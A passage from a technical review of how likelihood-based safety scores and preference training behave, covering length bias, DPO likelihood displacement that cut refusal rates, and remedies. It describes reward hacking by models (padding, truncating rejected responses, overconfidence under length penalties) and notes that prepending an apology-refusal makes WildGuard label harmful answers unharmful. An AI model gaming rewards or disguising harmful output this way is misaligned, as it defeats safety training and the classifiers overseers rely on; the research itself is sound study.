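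Averaging over the whole response gave an AUC of 0.758, slightly less than the first five tokens alone. Averaging separate AUCs for the 12 combinations of model and format reverses the order, with 0.750 for the whole response and 0.717 for the first five tokens. The results therefore don't clearly show that later tokens dilute the signal. Later tokens can help here because the model is writing its own response, so they also reflect what it has already written. A teacher-forced score of a fixed text doesn't have this advantage.

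The score's zero point does not reliably separate safe from harmful behaviour. Before generation, the average score favoured compliance in all 12 combinations, including two in which only 5% of responses were harmful. A higher score should also indicate more compliance, but Mistral averaged 4.51 in a format with a 5% attack success rate and 3.04 in one with an 80% rate. Park, Park and colleagues say that raw scores are not comparable across models or formats, so they calibrate the scores against harmless prompts in the same format.

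Small changes to the word lists moved the AUC by at most 0.018, so the result doesn't depend on a few entries. But the fixed lists did poorly on Qwen2.5-7B, where the AUC for the first five tokens ranged from 0.520 to 0.627. The researchers report that lists adapted to a model recover more of the signal.

### Why style survives averaging

Surface form competition, the division of probability among different wordings of the same answer, doesn't depend on length alone. Holtzman and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 has to explain why a bar closed. It gives "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the first is about 55 times as probable, although either would be a good explanation. When they instead scored the statement that the bar closed, given each explanation, its log-likelihood was about −12 in both cases.

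A length-averaged score still penalizes an answer for having many possible wordings. If an answer has $N$ equally likely wordings, each $T$ tokens long, the penalty is $(\log N)/T$ nats per token. In the example of S and C, this is about 0.28 for the refusal and 1.00 for the harmful answer, so the refusal still gains in the mean margin because it leaves less choice at each token.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest one reason averaging still works on many tests. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so the number of tokens roughly estimates how improbable a text is in general. Stock refusals break this pattern because a safety-trained model predicts their words much better than would be expected from how common those words are in general.

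*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* points out that competition can't change the ranking if the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the two best listed answers. A multiple-choice question with one-word answers may meet this condition, but S does not, because the gap is about 0.04 and the unlisted wordings have about 0.96.

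### Implicit rewards depend on exact words

Comparing a model with its reference can cancel the effect of stock phrasing that both models predict equally well, but preference training can make the score depend on particular words again. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with those of explicit reward models, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response instead of its token probabilities. That representation captures much of the response's meaning.

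The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four preferred responses expressed agreement and four rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had moved the implicit rewards for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

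The gradient helps explain this. A training step on one response changes the reward of another by a sum over pairs of their tokens. When a token $a$ in the preferred training response and a token $b$ in the other response have the same next-token probabilities $p$, their pair has the weight

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)^2,$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose "cannot" has a probability of 0.5, "won't" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. Training on "cannot" then has a weight of +0.42 for another response with "cannot" and −0.48 for one with "won't". Probabilities must sum to one, so making one refusal more likely takes probability from its closest rivals, which may be other refusals. The derivation assumes that the model's internal representations stay fixed, but the experiments trained the whole model and still found the effect.

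On UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about general chat, the gap was smaller. Implicit rewards were right for 64.6% of held-out pairs and 60.2% of paraphrased or translated ones, against 75.2% and 66.5% for explicit models. On mathematics and code, which neither had trained on, implicit rewards did better, at 72.0% against 62.1%. Leaving out the reference model did not eliminate the gap, so raw log-likelihoods used as rewards have the same weakness. Razin and colleagues did not test refusals, but a model that has learned to prefer "I cannot fulfill your request" might give a lower score to an equally safe refusal in other words.

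### Classifiers make the same mistake

Checking a likelihood score against a safety classifier may not reveal that the score relies on stock phrases, because some classifiers rely on them too. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal to harmful responses without changing anything else. Before the change, WildGuard-7B, a widely used classifier, correctly flagged 67% of 282 harmful responses. Putting one of three refusal sentences in front changed its verdict to unharmful for 37.72% of all 282, more than half of those it had flagged. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", did so for only 0.71%.

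More complete refusals changed the verdict more often. "I cannot." changed it in 4.63% of cases, "I cannot fulfill your request." in 21.35%, and a version that began with an apology in 37.72%. The fragment "fulfill your request." did not change any verdicts.

The training data may explain this. WildGuard's dataset contains 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled unharmful. A classifier trained on this data is therefore trained on no examples of harmful refusals. The association between refusing and being harmless is usually correct in ordinary use, but a response can apologize first and then give the harmful answer.

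Two classifiers changed their verdicts in only about 5% of cases, close to their rates for the control sentences. They had been trained on more varied safe responses, which also included explanations and offers of other help. The shortcut did appear in Llama Guard 3, whose labels Park, Park and colleagues used to test the Logit-Margin Score. A word-based score and a classifier may therefore agree because the same apology affects both.

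## How do models exploit length when trained on these scores?

Models trained to raise the log-likelihood of preferred responses often write longer responses, even though a raw log-likelihood gives long responses low scores. This can happen because a score only ranks finished responses, while training changes a model most on the pairs it currently ranks wrongly. Writing longer answers just to earn a better score is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what it was meant to measure.

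### Why training on a sum can lengthen responses

Take a preference loss that uses summed log-likelihoods and no reference model. For each pair the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, where $M$ is the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each pair then affects training in proportion to the weight

$$w = \sigma(-\beta M),$$

which is close to 1 if the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 if it ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

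Suppose one response has 300 tokens, the other has 200, every token has a log-probability of −1 nat, and β is 0.1. If people preferred the longer response, $M$ is −100 nats. If they preferred the shorter one, $M$ is +100 nats.

| Weight of the pair at the start of training (invented example) | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-likelihood | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
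| Mean log-likelihood, no target margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With summed log-likelihoods, the first kind of pair, in which the longer response is better, has about 22,000 times the weight of the second, in which the shorter one is better, because the second kind counts as already solved. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the first kind and very little from the pairs that could teach it to be brief. To correct a pair of the first kind, it has to gain 100 nats, for example by raising the log-likelihood of each of the 300 tokens by a third of a nat. At each of those positions except the last, the response continued when it could have ended, so the model also learns to continue its responses.

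This could seriously weaken safety training. Model C, which nearly always complies with a harmful request, has a raw margin of 288.7 nats in favour of the 12-token refusal. With β = 0.1, that pair has a weight of about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, so C would learn almost nothing from it. A harmless question for which people preferred a 300-token answer to a 12-token refusal would have a weight of almost 1. Training on both kinds of pair would teach C to answer harmless questions but leave its compliance with harmful requests unchanged.

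Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, their training method based on mean log-likelihood, so that it used the sum instead. The resulting models wrote long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for the model trained from a base version of Mistral and from 32.1% to 19.1% for the one trained from an instruction-tuned version. In most comparisons, dividing by length made responses shorter, by up to 25%.

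Two other measurements fit the weighting explanation. When the model was trained without dividing by length, the rank correlation between mean log-likelihood and length on held-out responses was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for ordinary SimPO. This model also tended to give the preferred response in a training pair a lower mean log-likelihood than the rejected one when the preferred response was shorter, and such pairs have almost no weight under a summed loss.

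Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), another method that compares summed log-likelihoods, also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. Models trained with CPO wrote responses that were on average 50% longer than those from models trained with SimPO. Starting from the instruction-tuned Mistral, CPO scored slightly higher than SimPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark with no length penalty (22.6% against 21.0%), but much lower on AlpacaEval 2 with the length adjustment (23.8% against 32.1%). The extra length may have helped CPO on Arena-Hard.

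Averaging log-likelihood over tokens does not guarantee short responses. SimPO models wrote responses up to 26% longer than DPO models did on AlpacaEval 2 and about 5% longer on Arena-Hard, although mean log-likelihood was more strongly correlated with length in the DPO model. The correlation on fixed responses therefore poorly predicts how long a model's own responses will be.

### Length gains under reward models and DPO

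DPO avoids the extreme weights because every pair starts with a relative margin of zero, but its models still tend to write longer responses after training. *A Long Way to Go* compared DPO with the older method, which uses the PPO algorithm for reinforcement learning from a separate reward model. The experiments used Llama-7B and three helpfulness datasets: WebGPT (general questions, with human preferences), Stack (technical questions, with preferences taken from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues, with automatically generated preferences).

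| Mean response length in tokens | Before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 |

DPO lengthened responses on all three datasets, but always by less than PPO did. The increases on Stack may understate the tendency, because responses there were already close to the length limit.

*A Long Way to Go* measures how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length. It sorts responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compares rewards before and after training within each group. Improvement within groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The rest came from a shift to longer responses, which the reward models scored higher, though longer responses could also be better.

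The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target length. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 56% of cases on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. Any preference the annotators may have for long answers can't fully explain these results. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the win rate on WebGPT was 48%, although these answers averaged 141 tokens and those from the model trained on the length formula averaged only 118. Training for length had evidently changed other things about the text. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, discouraged padding and led to more descriptive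 answers.

Reward models can turn a mild length bias in the preference data into a strong one in their scores. The longer response was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and their most confident judgements, right or wrong, tended to favour the longer response.

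Balancing the data by length had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, balancing worked well. The trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

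Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found a similar bias in a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Across 4,000 responses, longer ones tended to get higher rewards. PPO then increased average response length by 34% for a model based on Alpaca, but by only 7% for one based on LLaMA and 2% for one based on BLOOMZ. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF are only about three words longer on average than the rejected ones, so this is another case of a small difference in the data leading to a larger one in training.

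To reduce the bias, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together. A small one received inputs with added noise, which obscured the meaning and left length as one of the few usable clues. This left less about length for the main model to learn. They used only the main model for PPO. The Alpaca-based model's responses grew by 14% instead of 34%, and human annotators preferred them to those from ordinary PPO, with a 57% win rate counting ties as half.

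The KL penalty also limits how long responses grow. When Shen and colleagues removed it in a summarization task, the average length rose from 51 to 220, and GPT-4 judged the summaries worse. In *A Long Way to Go*, tripling the penalty on WebGPT cut PPO's responses from 230 to 120 tokens, but the model also gained much less reward. On RLCD, the same change barely affected length.

For safety, whether the bias favours longer or shorter responses depends on which responses people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, the harmlessness reward model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length among responses to the same prompt, so it slightly favoured shorter ones, and PPO did not increase length. The responses eventually began to look strange, which suggests that the trained model was exploiting other superficial features. HH-RLHF mixes harmlessness data with helpfulness data, and the latter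 may explain why reward rose with length in Shen and colleagues' model.

### Cutting responses short

Dividing by length creates a different way to exploit the score. The start of a response is often the hardest part to predict, so a shortened version can have a lower mean log-likelihood than the full text, even though its summed log-likelihood would be higher. A loss that lowers the mean log-likelihood of rejected responses can therefore favour making those responses short.

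A model ends a response by producing an end-of-sequence token, which has some probability at every position. If training raises this probability to $p$ throughout a rejected response, the other tokens share the remaining $1-p$, and the log-probability of each token that continues the response falls by $-\log(1-p)$ nats. SimPO's lowest target margin was 0.12 nats per token. If two long responses start with equal mean log-probabilities per token, the model could reach this target just by raising $p$ to 11.3% at every position in the rejected one. It would then stop such responses after about nine tokens on average, without learning anything about what makes them bad.

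A summed loss allows the same trick, which over 299 tokens would widen the margin by about 36 nats. Averaging keeps this incentive and adds another, because short texts tend to have lower mean log-likelihoods. REFA, a training method that also averages log-likelihoods, regularizes the end-of-sequence token so that a model can't lower its loss as easily by cutting poor responses short.

Truncation can raise a safety score without changing how often a model complies. If C ended its harmful answers early, its mean margin would rise from 0.14 to about 0.26 nats per token, but it would still begin to comply nearly every time. The truncated answers might be less harmful, since nine tokens leave little room for instructions, but even a short answer can contain something dangerous. C could also start giving incomplete answers to harmless questions.

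### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

Another approach is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for each token. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and trained the model to maximize

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{T}{100},$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score from a reward model and $T$ is the number of tokens. They ran the training four times with each of three penalties, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. At the highest setting, each token cost 0.08 points of reward.

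| Average result | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

An AUROC of 0.5 would mean the model was no more confident when right than when wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a researcher who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which indicates that the penalty caused the damage.

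Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias leads the model to exploit another. Expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. But confidence rose only slightly, which may not explain the whole 15-point drop in accuracy. A model that writes less may also work through less of the problem before it answers. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

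Length may also be linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people describing a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. Rewarding short responses could therefore also reward sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy.

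The experiment used an explicit reward model, but the result is also relevant to preference training. At its exact optimum, DPO with a length penalty would produce the same model as maximizing the implicit reward minus a fixed amount per token, subject to the usual KL penalty. Real training may not reach that optimum, so the side effects could differ.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show where a bias went

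Lamparth and colleagues prove that a fixed test set can miss such a shift. Their proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The flawed reward is the sum of all three, and the true reward is quality alone. The correction subtracts length, which leaves confidence plus quality.

In the test set, the three features are independent. In the responses a model generates, they can be correlated, for example if its longer answers also tend to be better. The proof assumes that before training the model's features follow a normal distribution with mean zero, variances of one and a correlation matrix $\Sigma$. If the reward gives the features the weights $c$, then optimizing it with the usual KL penalty moves their averages to

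$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma c.$$

Removing length from the reward changes $c$ from $(1,1,1)$ to $(0,1,1)$, so average confidence after training changes by $-\Sigma_{12}/\beta$ and average quality by $-\Sigma_{13}/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{12}$ and $\Sigma_{13}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. Removing length therefore also lowers the average of any trait that correlates positively with length in the model's own responses.

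The next table sets β to 1 and gives the four cases in the proof.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but another bias shifts |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | −0.5 | Slightly negative | Bias substitution |
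| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any change in confidence, up or down, counts as a shift. The test set, both versions of the reward and the true quality of every test response are the same in all four cases, so any score computed from them is also the same, including ranking accuracy and the correlation between the reward and true quality. The only difference is the model that the researcher trains with the reward, and the test set contains no information about that model. For DPO, the result applies to corrections made directly to the implicit reward and to benchmarks, such as RewardBench, that compare implicit rewards on fixed pairs.

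This proof shows that such cases exist, not that fixed tests are always uninformative. It also relies on test responses that are distributed differently from those of the model before training. If the test responses come from that model and β is known, a researcher can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to responses with high rewards. The estimate becomes unreliable when training would favour responses that the original model rarely produces.

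Lamparth and colleagues propose training one model with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then comparing their responses. A version that takes less compute is to generate several responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. The researcher should measure true quality, or the best available substitute, along with features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They prove that this is enough to identify the outcome if the measurements are accurate and cover every relevant bias. In practice, the comparison can only rule out shifts in the measured features.

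They recommend repeating the comparison with at least two starting models, because the outcome can depend on the starting model alone. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. A correction that shrinks the scores may weaken training as a whole. For example, halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β.

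One of their tests shows how a standard check can be misleading. They applied a published method, which estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend, to five reward models. Across all responses to the AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models then favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Choosing the best of several responses means comparing responses to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation didn't measure the bias that affects the choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

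Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections for reward biases, and none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. For five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those cases the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. For twelve others, the original studies reported an improvement in the models' own responses but didn't measure enough other features to rule out such a shift.

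### Do longer answers earn better safety ratings?

If people prefer longer answers and mistake them for safer ones, length could influence safety training through the preference labels, before anyone computes a likelihood. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, studied 26,804 choices that clinicians made between pairs of medical answers from 13 language models. The clinicians did not know which model wrote each answer, and they also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to 2. The answers they preferred were generally longer.

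Elhassan and colleagues checked whether clinicians had also rated their preferred answer as safer in 5,168 comparisons with complete data. Clinicians rated the preferred answer more harmless in 54.0% of cases, equally harmless in 42.0% and less harmless in 4.0%. When they rated the two answers differently on harmlessness, they preferred the safer one about 93% of the time. Preference was a weak signal of safety mainly because so many pairs tied on harmlessness, and other qualities decided those choices.

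Length may have been one of those qualities, but the study doesn't isolate its effect from those of clarity and completeness, which are real merits that the clinicians rated directly. A statistical model using all three predicted the choices slightly better than one using accuracy and harmlessness, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how much the features improve on a prediction made without them) of 0.588 against 0.551. The two sets of features overlap considerably, since a model using all the features, including signs of refusal or referral, reached only 0.731.

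Clinicians gave a failing harmlessness rating, −1 or −2, to 49.7% of the longer answers and 22.6% of the shorter ones. Difficult cases may explain part of this gap, because the failure rate also rose from 22.0% for shorter case descriptions to 36.9% for longer ones. Length may have helped an answer win a comparison, but there is no sign in these figures that it improved the safety rating.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared how two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B responded to harmful requests. One was trained on fixed refusals, and the other on longer responses that explain what is wrong with each request. Because judges might reward explanations that merely sounded safe, the study also rescored the responses to 520 harmful requests in three other ways.

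| Result on harmful requests (lower is safer) | Trained on fixed refusals | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rated unsafe by Llama Guard 3 | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| Mean StrongREJECT score | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| Contained usable harmful detail | 23.5% | 20.8% |

The model trained on explanations did better on all three measures. The first two scores fell by about a fifth, but the share of responses with usable harmful detail fell by only about a ninth (roughly 14 responses). Some of the improvement in the first two scores may therefore come from safer-sounding text rather than less harmful content. The two sets of training responses differed in content as well as length, so we can't tell from this comparison whether length itself made any difference.

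## Can a margin grow during training while the model becomes less safe?

A margin can grow while a model becomes less safe, because the margin depends only on the difference between two likelihoods. Both likelihoods can fall while the margin grows, as long as the rejected response's likelihood falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, which may be harmful. Researchers have seen this happen in models trained only to refuse.

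### One margin, two outcomes

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a harmful request: a harmful answer and two refusals of five tokens each. The preference data mark one refusal as better than the other, perhaps because it is more polite. Training could end in either of these ways:

| Probability (invented) | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
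| Rejected refusal | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| **Margin (nats)** | **0** | **2.30** | **2.30** |
| **Chance of refusing** | **80%** | **88%** | **11%** |

The preferred refusal ends up ten times as probable as the rejected one in both outcomes. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss therefore falls from 0.69 to 0.58 whether the model ends up refusing 88% of the time or 11% of the time. Dividing by length doesn't separate the two outcomes either, because the mean margin is 0.46 nats per token in both.

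The same problem can arise when the rejected response is harmful. Training may make that exact text less probable while other wordings of the same instructions become more probable.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when preferred responses become less probable while the preference loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as another polite refusal, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

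### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues first produced displacement with single-token responses, where length can't play a role. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

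Their main safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

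| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training often gives up some safety for helpfulness, but that can't explain the drop because these models weren't trained on helpfulness data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one case in which Gemma-2B-IT initially refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO.

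For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The margin on such a pair shows which refusal the model favours, but it doesn't compare refusing with complying, and no length correction can change that. Choosing at random between responses with the same label gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals was not the cause either. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full data.

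Razin and colleagues don't claim that this always happens, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully on many models. They trained models on the models' own responses, which makes near-identical pairs common when a model already refuses most of the time.

### Why similar responses cause displacement

A language model turns a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and each token in its vocabulary also has a vector. A token's logit is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. A step of preference training moves the prompt's vector along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens' vectors have in common, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

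Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first of which roughly represents negative meaning, and "No" minus "Never" is (0, 2). The training step adds this difference to the prompt's vector.

| Token (invented) | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | +2 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never | (2, −1) | −2 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | +4 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

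The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 4 nats, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". Real training also changes the tokens' vectors, which stay fixed in this example.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, then

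$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. The score is not normalized for length. If every internal vector were the same unit vector, the score would be $T_w(T_l - T_w)$. A 12-token refusal preferred to a 300-token answer would score 3,456, and reversing the preference would give −86,400. Real vectors differ, but for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of their inner products were positive. High-scoring pairs therefore often had a longer rejected response.

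The researchers tested the CHES score by training models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its ranking. The preferred responses lost more likelihood in sets with higher scores, and gained likelihood in the lowest-scoring sets. Two other measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their final internal vectors, didn't predict displacement. Neither is a simple difference in length, so length may account for part of CHES's success in this test.

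For the safety data, they used a length-normalized version that replaces the sums with averages:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}} = \langle \bar h_w, \bar h_l\rangle - \lVert \bar h_w\rVert^2, \qquad \bar h_w = \frac{H_w}{T_w}, \quad \bar h_l = \frac{H_l}{T_l}.$$

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a term that directly trains the model to produce the preferred responses also raised refusal rates, but by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores, so selecting such pairs might give much of the same benefit without computing CHES. Training on responses from a variety of models, with labels from people, also avoided the drop in refusals.

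### When both likelihoods move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a more general explanation, which they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, that is, the directions in which changing the model's parameters would raise each one fastest. After one small DPO step, the log-likelihoods change by approximately

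$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The margin always grows or stays the same, but each likelihood can move either way. For example, if $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 16$ and the inner product is 6, the preferred response changes by $-2C$ and the rejected one by $-10C$. If we swap the two gradients, the preferred response gains $10C$ and the rejected one gains $2C$. A harmful rejected response would then become more likely during safety training. In experiments on Reddit summaries, both likelihoods rose overall in Mistral 7B and both fell in Llama-3 8B.

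Length matters because longer responses often have larger gradients. Suppose the rejected response in the example is twice as long as the preferred one. Dividing by length halves its gradient relative to the other, so both squared gradient norms become 4 and the inner product becomes 3. The preferred response's log-likelihood now rises and the rejected one's falls. Dividing by length can therefore reduce displacement that comes from unequal lengths, but it doesn't always. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, both mean log-likelihoods still fell under SimPO, which trains on mean log-likelihood.

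They also found that shared words increase entanglement. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets and varied how much text followed the label. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the correct one became more likely during training. When both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct one became less likely, though the drop was smaller with a shorter shared ending. The gradients for the two labels pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were nearly parallel.

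Yuan and colleagues prove that single-token pairs behave well, but they assume that the prompt's vector stays fixed and that the model initially gives several tokens equal probability. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes". The responses there were also single tokens, but "Yes" displaced "No" because the prompt's vector moved.

### Remedies and what they did to sampled behaviour

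One remedy is to train refusals and harmful answers separately. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that DPO stops pushing up the safe response once the margin is wide enough. Their loss, DOOR, has separate terms for the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_u^{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_u \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

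The left term trains the model to refuse even after the first few tokens of a harmful answer, $y_u^{<k}$. The other term makes the harmful answer less likely than under the reference model. The W-DOOR variant gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". The researchers attacked the trained models and judged their outputs.

| Llama-3-8B, sampled responses | Original | Refusal examples only | DPO | DOOR | W-DOOR |
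|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harmful answer already begun | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Attack success, optimized suffix added to request | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Attack success, conversation of several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Refusals on XSTest, a test for over-refusal | 40.9% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |

Training only on refusals, including ones that interrupt a harmful answer, produced most of the improvement against attacks in which the harmful answer has already been started. Using separate loss terms helped further, but no method helped much against multi-turn attacks.

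DPO lowered the probability of refusal tokens after a harmful beginning. Yet the attack success rate on such beginnings also fell, from 54.7% to 21.0% in Llama-3-8B and from 34.6% to 6.0% in Gemma-2-2B. A fall in the preferred response's likelihood therefore doesn't prove that a model has become less safe, but it is a reason to check what the model writes.

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) keep a single margin but multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below 1. Compared with DPO, this raises the likelihood of preferred responses but shrinks the margin. They report that it beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, and in direct comparisons of responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against rejected responses that are already improbable, so the model keeps learning from preferred ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference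 Alignment* looks for small changes to the model that raise the preferred response's likelihood and lower the rejected one's, which rules out steps that merely widen the margin.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty meant to keep a model close to its reference. They show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies this penalty only to the responses in the training data, so the loss doesn't guarantee that other responses stay near their original probabilities.

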